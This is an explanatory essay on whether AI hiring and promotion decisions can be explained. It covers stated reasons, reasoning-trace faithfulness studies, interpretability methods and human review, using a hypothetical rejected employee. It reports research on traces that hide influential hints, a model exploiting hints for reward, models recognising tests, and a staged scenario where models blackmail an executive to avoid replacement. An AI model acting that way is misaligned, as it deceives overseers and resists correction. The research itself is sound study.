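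Their own test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They turned seven sets of data into short descriptions and put yes-or-no questions about them to 18 models. One set described employees, and the question was whether each was likely to leave soon. Five other models then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar case that differed in one or two facts. They did this once knowing only its original answer, and once with its explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

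(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. Across the 18 models, this score ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations improved the predictions.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had joined only recently, while Claude cited a combination of factors including her low salary and junior position. The researchers changed the description to give her more education and a longer time at the company, after which the two models disagreed. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they had read its own explanation and wrong when they had read the other model's, which showed that the explanations reflected a real difference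 in criteria.

But that advantage is small on average. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with a different model's explanation of the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, but that any sensible account of why someone might give that answer would have provided most of the benefit.

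Some explanations also failed badly. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. When asked whether a car should swerve, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than steer into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. This example doesn't seem typical, though. In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not.

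When a model gives different answers to the same question, its explanation should include that uncertainty, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did. The model recommends Nadia in 48% of runs, but its explanation presents her lack of budget experience as decisive.

These results are compatible with the less favourable ones because the two sets measure different things. Someone who reads that Nadia lacks budget experience might infer that the model gives weight to management experience in general, and correctly predict its verdict on many other applicants. But they would have no reason to expect the career gap to matter. An explanation can therefore be informative on average and still omit the factor an individual worker most needs to know about.

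In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind show whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, but don't examine its inner workings. An employer can still use the tests, because an explanation that contradicts the model's own behaviour is no basis for a letter to Nadia.

### What an employer can do with a stated reason

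The favourable evidence makes the model's reasons worth reading, but the rest of the evidence gives an employer good grounds to check them before passing them on. A stated reason is best treated as a suggestion of what to test. The model's reference to budgets pointed the company to a fact it might not have thought of, and one edit to the file showed that the fact made little or no measurable difference.

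The company should collect reasons from many runs, because the one in Nadia's letter came from a single run and another might have produced a different complaint. It also needs to test a list of facts, such as career gaps, parental leave, part-time work, age and sex, whether or not the model mentions them. The company would never have found the gap from the model's explanations. Testing only the reasons the model gives can show an employer that they are unsound, but it won't reveal what they leave out.

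If a decision counts as automated under the GDPR, the employer has to explain the principles "actually applied". If it copies the sentence about budgets into its letter, it gives Nadia a reason that the system's behaviour doesn't support. The tests suggest instead that her career gap lowered her chances, that budget experience made no clear difference, and that the model came close to recommending her anyway.

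## Judging whether a reasoning trace can serve as an explanation

Many language models now work through a task in writing before they answer, listing facts, comparing options and sometimes changing course. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to several pages, and Nadia's employer could keep it too.

A reasoning trace can influence a model's verdict because it comes before the verdict, unlike a reason the model writes afterward. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this influence using prompts that three models answered with a particular element over 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted text into the trace to steer the model away from that element, the share of answers containing it fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

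But the model still has the whole file when it computes the verdict, so Nadia's career gap can affect the result in two ways. It can make "No" more likely directly, whatever the trace contains, or it can change which sentences the model writes in the trace. Either can happen without the model writing that the gap counted.

An employer might file the trace as the record of its decision because the trace already exists, dates from the moment of the decision, and reads like a conscientious manager's notes. A vendor can also sell it as transparency. European law requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and a step-by-step text appears to provide one. Some researchers make the same assumption. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

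Suppose the company's system produced a trace before it rejected Nadia. The trace covers her appraisals and her two projects, and includes this passage: "There is a 14-month gap in her employment. This may have been leave, so I should focus on her leadership record." It concludes that she isn't ready. A manager would gather from this that the gap didn't affect the decision. But in repeated runs, as before, the system recommends Nadia 48% of the time with the gap and 60% without it.

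### The hint experiment

To find out how often traces leave out something that mattered, researchers plant a factor whose influence they can check. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure. A model first answers a multiple-choice question with no hint, and picks, say, B. It then gets the same question with an added line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model still picks B, or switches to D, the researcher discards the case. If it switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having changed the answer, and a classifier checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The result is a simple share:

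acknowledgement rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that changed to match the hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They steered models toward an answer, for example by attributing it to an authority, and found that the models followed such cues without mentioning them. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes their study as rejecting the simple picture in which the question determines the trace, which then determines the answer.

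Those researchers prompted their models to write out steps. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hints to test two models that had been specially trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so an employer can't assume that a long trace is complete. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

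Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and 7,161 of the traces (69.7%) acknowledged them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor guide to its rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that traces have improved. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's study used more explicit hints and a classifier with a looser standard, and the vendor may have updated the model between the two studies.

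The rate also varied with the kind of hint. When Young told the models that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 79.4% of the traces acknowledged the hint. When Young told them that they had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, only 35.5% did. An employer might easily give a model a similar hint, such as a note in Nadia's file that the system turned her down last year. The model may then follow that verdict and produce a trace that covers only her qualifications.

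Young ran each version of a question only once. Some answers would have changed even without the hint, particularly on hard questions, and omitting a hint that had no effect is not a flaw in a trace, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

The test also excludes every case in which the answer stays the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models keep their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases, and many traces omit the hint in these cases too. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a factor had no influence. For example, Nadia's gap lowers the probability of "Yes" in every run, including those that end in a recommendation.

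### When the information comes from a file

A personnel file doesn't contain an instruction about which answer the model should give. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to Nadia's case. The researchers gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. Some models' answers followed those leanings, and the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

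The researchers varied the source and form of the information. It came either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had retrieved, and it was either a plain summary of the person's views or raw material, such as emails, notes or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a retrieved document than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer it than when it was stated. The difference between message and document ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Misreading the raw material does not fully explain these results, because in a separate check on 11 of the models, each identified which way the material pointed more than 80% of the time.

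Instructions didn't reliably help. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference for seven of the 15 models, but in some cases only because the traces became less complete when the information was in the message.

A promotion system would usually retrieve Nadia's file, and the model would have to infer her career gap from the dates of two jobs. Gema and colleagues found the fewest acknowledgements under this combination of conditions. If the system can also read her manager's emails, it might pick up the manager's dislike of career breaks and tailor its recommendation to it without recording this in the trace. The study's percentages don't apply to promotions, because agreeing with a user's politics is a different task from assessing a candidate. The standard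 for acknowledgement was also strict, since a trace that mentioned the user's views counted only if it stated an intention to follow them.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The choice of standard can change the results substantially. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for telltale phrases and found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of traces. The second added a vote by three language models on the traces without a match, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer in each trace and found that it had in 69.7%.

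The disagreement was largest for two of the five kinds of hint:

| Hint | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

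The combined method accepts any trace that contains one of the phrases, even if the model mentions the professor but writes that it will work out the answer itself. Sonnet rejects such a trace. Of the traces with a professor's hint, 883 passed the combined method but not Sonnet, while only 2 passed Sonnet but not the combined method.

The classifiers would disagree about Nadia's trace in the same way. A search for "gap" would find the word, but a judge checking whether the trace gives the gap as a reason would answer no, because the passage dismisses it. The stricter standard suits an explanation better. A trace that dismisses the gap is arguably worse than one that omits it, because a reader will conclude that someone has already dealt with the question.

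A vendor could also choose a classifier that favors its product. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet. Young compared the classifiers with each other but not with human judgments, so the study can't show which is right.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested several automatic measures of faithfulness against about 1,300 traces that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. One standard measure deletes the steps of a trace one at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. A trace gets a high faithfulness score if the answer depends heavily on its steps.

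On the traces for which these scores were available, the measure tended to score unfaithful traces higher than faithful ones. Given one of each at random, it scored the faithful trace higher only about 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers plausibly suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so deleting the step changes little, while a rationalisation built around a particular answer is more likely to fail when a step is removed.

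A language model acting as a judge did better, ranking the pair correctly 78% of the time. Its accuracy was 83% on traces that led to correct answers and 68% on those that led to wrong ones. Promotion decisions have no known correct answers to check against, so an employer using such a judge wouldn't know which figure applied to Nadia's trace.

The human labels have limits too. Angdembay and colleagues show a maths problem that Llama-3.1-8B first answered with E. After a hint, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. They note that nothing on the surface distinguishes this derivation from genuine reasoning, so a person who sees only the trace cannot tell that it is unfaithful. A measure that agrees well with human readers may therefore partly measure how plausible a trace is.

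### Whether an incomplete trace is still useful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint experiment itself. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, so any readable account of them has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

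In the hint experiment on three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed. The next step was to sample many traces for each question. With 16 traces from gemma-3-4b-it in which the professor's hint had worked, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For the two Llama models, it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or in marks next to an answer, extra traces made almost no difference with any model.

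So an employer could learn more from many traces than from one, much as it can with stated reasons. But this doesn't support filing a single trace. Nadia receives one decision, and if its trace omits the factor she could challenge, it doesn't help her that another run might have included it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a stronger case for traces. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a trace to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. A trace can thus be unfaithful in the strict sense and still contain the information a monitor needs.

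The argument depends on the task being too hard to do without writing out intermediate steps. If the system had to work out Nadia's bonus from thirty pages of rules, it would probably need to write down intermediate results, which an auditor could find in the trace. But a gap between two dates is easy to detect, and it can make "No" more likely without any written steps. METR's finding is therefore least reassuring about factors like this gap, which are the ones that matter most in a discrimination case.

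Traces reveal more than the answers that follow them. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched traces and answers for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. With GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained such words, and none of the answers did.

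These figures probably overstate what the traces disclose. The search accepted ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons, especially in a long text. But the gap is still wide enough that an employer should keep the trace and compare it with the reason it plans to give. If the trace lists Nadia's career break as a reason against her and the answer mentions only budgets, that would be important evidence.

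An employer can't assume that the traces of next year's model will be as informative as those of this year's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the traces of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, are less reliable to monitor than its predecessor's.

### One résumé under different names

A factor that the trace never mentions may still influence the decision through the trace. To study this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept each résumé the same but varied the name among four, which suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. Models' traces almost never mention such biases, so reading the traces would not reveal them.

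The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied. On average, 46% of the answers favoured an interview. They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, then had the model write a new continuation from each sentence of each trace and recorded the verdict. Comparing the share of "yes" verdicts just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence shifted the verdict. They made this comparison for groups of similar sentences, because a single continuation is weak evidence of one sentence's effect.

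Some of the effects would surprise a recruiter. For one résumé, the sentence "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised it by up to 7.5 points. Remarks that the candidate had held more senior jobs often lowered the chance.

Macar and colleagues compared the Black woman's name with the white man's, the pair for which earlier research had found the largest difference in decisions. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often under the Black woman's name, though the correlation was weak, at 0.25. In a statistical model that treated the sentences as steps between the name and the verdict, they accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

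That percentage is less reliable because it comes from a regression, not from the new continuations. A regression can't easily distinguish a sentence that changes the verdict from one that only states it. According to the study, "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanies a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own. The study also covers only one small model and résumés selected because the answers varied.

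A second experiment gives more direct evidence that a hidden factor can influence the answer through the trace. The researchers collected 40 traces in which another model had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the same model finish each opening 100 times without the hint. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The word "Wait", which often marks second thoughts, also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

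Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In Nadia's case, the gap might make the model a little more likely to write that she has led "only two projects" than that she has "led two projects to completion", and less likely to reconsider. Every sentence in the trace could still be true and relevant, so a reviewer who checked each one against her file would find nothing wrong.

A trace can also have the opposite fault and give a reason, before the decision, that has next to no effect on it. The researchers studied an invented scenario in which models blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The traces contained sentences about the model's own survival, which look like the motive. But when the researchers resampled the traces until such sentences no longer appeared, the models' decisions hardly changed.

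*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés and found that asking them for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias in their decisions and may have increased it in some models.

### What a stored trace proves in a dispute

Suppose Nadia appeals and the company hands over the trace. If the company also kept her file, the instructions and the model version, the trace proves that the system generated this text before it rejected her. It can also prove that the system made certain errors. If the system wrote in the trace that she has led no projects, but her file lists two, it misread her record, and nobody needs to rerun the model to show this.

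If the trace counted the gap against her, that would be strong evidence for Nadia, though the blackmail study shows why the panel should still ask for a test. The company's actual argument is that the trace set the gap aside, so the gap can't have mattered. How much weight this deserves depends on how often traces acknowledge a factor that did matter. Suppose the appeals panel starts out thinking that there is an even chance the gap lowered her prospects, and that a trace never blames a gap that had no effect. With Young's average acknowledgement rate of about 70%, the probability that the gap mattered, given a trace that doesn't count it against her, is:

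(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.23

The trace would then be real evidence in the company's favor, but would still leave an almost one-in-four chance that the gap counted. At the 25% acknowledgment rate Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that probability is 43%. If traces practically never acknowledge the factor, as with the names on the résumés, the probability stays at 50% and the trace gives the panel no evidence either way. No one has measured the rate for career gaps, but the panel has reason to expect a low one because a model has to infer a gap from a retrieved file.

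The panel wouldn't need such an estimate if it had the results of the repeated runs. A measured difference of 12 points is stronger evidence than a proposal in the model's reasoning trace to focus on something else.

The company also can't use the trace to show why this run ended in "No", since every run that recommends Nadia produces a trace that leads just as smoothly to "Yes". An employer that was free to rerun the system after a complaint could pick the trace that looked best. The panel should therefore accept only a trace that the company stored when it made the decision, and ask how many times the company ran the file before deciding.

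## Looking inside the model

Nadia's file, the system's stated reason and its reasoning trace are all text. Between reading the file and writing the verdict, the model does a great deal of arithmetic that no appeals panel sees. Researchers who have a copy of a model can record this arithmetic. In some cases they can also work out which concepts the numbers represent, and change the numbers.

As a language model processes a file, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token at every layer. These numbers, called *activations*, differ from one file to the next, unlike the model's weights. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because it helps represent many unrelated concepts at once.

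### Directions that stand for a concept

Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. One method starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe women or men. The analyst averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a *direction*, and the position of a new text's activations along it indicates which set the text resembles.

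If the analyst did this with Nadia's file, the activations would almost certainly place her among the women. That would prove very little, because her name is in the file and the model needs information about her sex to write "she". To find out whether this information affects the verdict, the analyst has to change the activations along that direction, and nothing else, and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers call this an intervention. It resembles deleting a fact from the file, but it changes the activations and leaves the file as it is.

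### Race and sex in a hiring test

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used an intervention of this kind on hiring decisions. They gave language models 111 real résumés from the IT sector and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages across the four.

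The instructions seemed to work in a bare version of the task, where the interview rates of four open models differed by no more than about 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions, the difference for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points.

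These differences favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Similar differences remained after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, so that language does not appear to explain them.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. When the researchers asked the commercial models for brief reasoning before the verdict, the racial difference disappeared. It returned when they told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An employer that audits a model with a simplified prompt could therefore approve a system that discriminates once it receives the company's real instructions.

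Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the commercial models' written justifications. The researchers also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's justifications for 63 résumés on which its verdict changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. One of these résumés showed a military background. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model listed that background and the plain formatting as minor concerns and recommended an interview. It rejected the candidate on the same two grounds when the name was Todd Baker.

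### How the internal correction works

Karvonen and Marks computed their directions for race and sex from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. They divided each number by how much it normally varies, so that a few very large numbers wouldn't dominate, and then scaled the direction to a length of 1.

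They then calculated the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along the direction. While the model reads a résumé, the correction moves every activation to that midpoint:

new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose activations from women's files average +3 along the direction for sex and those from men's files average −1, so the midpoint is +1. If an activation from Nadia's file is at +2.6, the correction subtracts 1.6 times the direction. If an activation from a male colleague's file is at −0.8, the correction adds 1.8 times the direction. Both end up at +1, and their positions in all perpendicular directions stay the same. The correction applies to race and sex together, at every token and every layer.

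With the correction, the differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The researchers also checked for damage to the models' general ability, using a standard multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and recorded the overall share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
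|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. If the model had favoured one of two equally large groups by 12 points, raising the other group to the same level would increase the overall rate by only 6 points. The actual increase was 13.5 points, so the correction probably made the model more lenient with everyone. An employer that used the correction would have to recheck its pass mark.

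The most persuasive result comes from résumés without names. The researchers added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white. Deleting names from applications would not have removed this preference. The correction largely removed it, even though its directions came from scenarios that state or signal race in other ways. A career gap can be a similar clue to an applicant's sex.

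The study has limits that matter for Nadia. Karvonen and Marks tested the correction only on the four open models in the table, generally used prompts without a detailed job description, and did not examine age, pregnancy or disability. They also report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan only halved racial bias in two small models and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. An employer would therefore have to test any such correction with its own prompts and files.

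### Searching for concepts without naming them first

To calculate a direction, someone has to choose a concept and collect examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder* can find concepts that nobody has named. It is a small additional network that converts one activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then uses the non-zero numbers to approximate the original activation. Training rewards a close approximation and few non-zero numbers, which pushes each number, called a feature, towards representing one recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is strongly active.

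A feature's label is only an interpretation, so researchers check its role by subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, 2026) did this with five small open models on maths, science and logic questions. They identified the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Subtracting these shared features reduced the probability of the answer, while subtracting the same number of other features chosen at random had almost no effect.

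However, the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median effect. Some features that influenced the answer also matched nothing in the written reasoning. If an analyst found that a "maternity leave" feature was active while the model was processing Nadia's file, that would be a good reason to run a test, but it wouldn't show that leave had counted against her.

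Karvonen and Marks tried to use such features to predict which models would be biased. Models seemed to show more bias later when more of their influential features concerned race or sex. But the researchers had only a few models and many ways to analyse them, so they warn that the pattern may not be real. Their attempts to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

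### Tracing one answer through the model

Features show which concepts are active, but an explanation also needs to show how they led to the answer. An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows the steps from prompt to output for one prompt and one output token. Its points are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs, and its lines show how much each point contributes to later ones.

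Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as a step in its computation, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

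Graphs can also show that a model's account of how it reached an answer is false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total while another works out the last digit. But when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, as schools teach.

The researchers acknowledge large gaps in the method. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also built the graphs from a substitute model, in which interpretable features replace some of the original's components. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of cases. The test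 left out easy predictions, so the figure would be higher for ordinary text. For any single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. But nobody can interpret those terms, and the substitute may still reach the output in a different way. Each graph is therefore a hypothesis until an intervention on the original model supports it.

Another limitation would affect Nadia's file in particular. Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one part of a text to another. The graphs show what information attention moves, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. To notice the gap between Nadia's jobs,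 a model has to compare the end date of one job with the start date of the next, probably using attention. A graph of her rejection might therefore omit the step that the appeals panel wants to understand.

The work is also slow. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a personnel file can contain thousands. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines.

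### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, a newer technique from Anthropic, is much faster. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations affects the chance of every token in the model's vocabulary appearing, at that point or later in the text, and average this over 1,000 texts. An analyst can then enter an activation and get a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say. Once the averages exist, each reading requires little computation and no further training.

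The words on the list don't have to appear in the prompt or the answer. When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list before the model answers "8". In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changes the answer to "6".

The lens could help employers judge their audits. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario with an opportunity for blackmail, and the list included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never blackmailed anyone in this scenario at first, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed such patterns. Language models can also recognise bias tests, so a vendor could check in the same way whether its product treats applicants fairly only when it recognises a test.

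The lens would be less useful for explaining Nadia's rejection. Each word on the list is a single token, so the idea of penalising someone for parental leave might appear as scattered words or not at all. The list also doesn't show how the words relate, so if it contained "gap", "mother" and "commitment", an analyst couldn't tell whether the model had treated the gap as a sign of low commitment or had ruled that out. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

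The patterns that the lens reads also account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A fact can therefore influence an output without passing through the part of the model that the lens reads. If a model has learned to mark down career gaps automatically, the lens may not reveal it. The researchers do not claim that the lens is sufficient even for their own purpose of detecting dangerous behaviour.

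### What Nadia could learn from this

The repeated runs did not show whether the model was reacting to Nadia's gap itself or to an association between gaps and women. An intervention could help answer this.

The analyst would neutralise the direction for sex, leave the file as it is, and repeat the comparison. Suppose the results are:

| Version of the model | With the gap | Without the gap | Difference |
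|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 60% | 12 points |
| Sex direction neutralised | 57% | 61% | 4 points |

The penalty for the gap has fallen by 8 points, so most of the penalty seems to depend on information related to sex. The analyst has to test both files, because the correction can change everyone's chances, as it did with Gemma-3 12B. This comparison also needs more runs than the earlier tests. The margin of error on the 8-point fall would be about 14 points with 200 runs in each of the four cells, and about 4 points with 2,000.

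This would be valuable but not conclusive evidence in a discrimination case. The direction for sex may also represent related concepts, such as caring for children. If neutralising it did not reduce the penalty, the model might still be penalising motherhood through a pattern the direction doesn't capture. Neutralising sex might also lower Nadia's chances overall, since the models Karvonen and Marks tested tended to favour women.

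None of this fully explains her rejection. The intervention measures an average over thousands of runs, and an attribution graph could at best show part of what made "No" likely. Her result also depended on a random draw. A correction by the company now would change how the system treats later applicants, but it would not explain what the original system did in her case.

Nadia's employer couldn't run the test in any case if it rents the model from a vendor. A company that runs a model with public weights could, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers free software for drawing attribution graphs of such models. The company would still need specialists to run the tests and interpret the results. With a closed model, only the vendor or someone it gives access to can look inside, so Nadia would depend on the vendor to report what it found.

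## Having a person review the decision

Even if an employer can't look inside its model, it can have a person read Nadia's file and decide again. Human review means that someone with the information and authority to change the decision examines the system's output. Nadia's manager did less than that. The manager checked only the output about her projects and didn't consider whether she should lead a team.

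### What a reviewer needs

A simpler case shows what the manager's check lacked. Suppose the company also runs a program that recommends a written warning for anyone absent more than ten days in six months. It flags one of Nadia's colleagues for 16 days of absence. The reviewer's screen shows the 16 days, the limit and the recommendation. The recommendation follows from the other two, so a reviewer who sees nothing else will approve the warning.

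The program reads an attendance database that records only whether someone was at work. Another department keeps the leave records, which show that the company had approved 11 of the 16 days as family leave. The law forbids the company to count those days against an employee, which leaves five, half the limit. A faithful explanation of the flag would not have exposed the mistake, because the program did count 16 days and compare them with ten. To find it, the reviewer had to check the leave records, which the program never reads, or ask the colleague.

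A reviewer needs the underlying records, including those outside the system. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted in Zwenne (2022), support this. Under them, a decision is not "solely" automated if a person reviews the system's recommendation and considers other factors in the final decision. California's rule on corroboration also lets a reviewer use other information, but there the information can support a dismissal after the fact.

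The reviewer also needs time. Someone who has to review 100 flags in four hours has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read the screen but not to get an answer from another department.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the same guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A company can grant this authority formally but undermine it in practice. For example, most reviewers will learn to confirm warnings if they can do so with one click but have to justify every cancellation to a director.

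Finally, the reviewer should reach a conclusion before seeing the system's. This matters less for the absence flag, where the leave records settle the question. But whether Nadia is ready to lead a team is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who already knows the system's answer can find support for it in almost any file. So the company should give the reviewer her file and the criteria for the post, without the system's recommendation, score or stated reason. The reviewer writes down a decision and the reasons for it before opening the system's output. If the two decisions differ, the reviewer checks whether the system picked up something they missed, such as an old appraisal, and records why they kept or changed their view.

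A reviewer who receives only rejected applicants can guess the system's verdict before opening the file, so the company should include some applicants the system recommended. This makes the procedure even slower, and a company that bought the system to save reading time may object. It could limit full reviews to rejections, close cases, and enough other applicants that the reviewer can't guess the verdict in advance.

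Even a careful reviewer may hold the career gap against Nadia, perhaps without realising it. But the reviewer has put their reasons in writing, and Nadia can question the reviewer about them.

### The Uber and Ola cases

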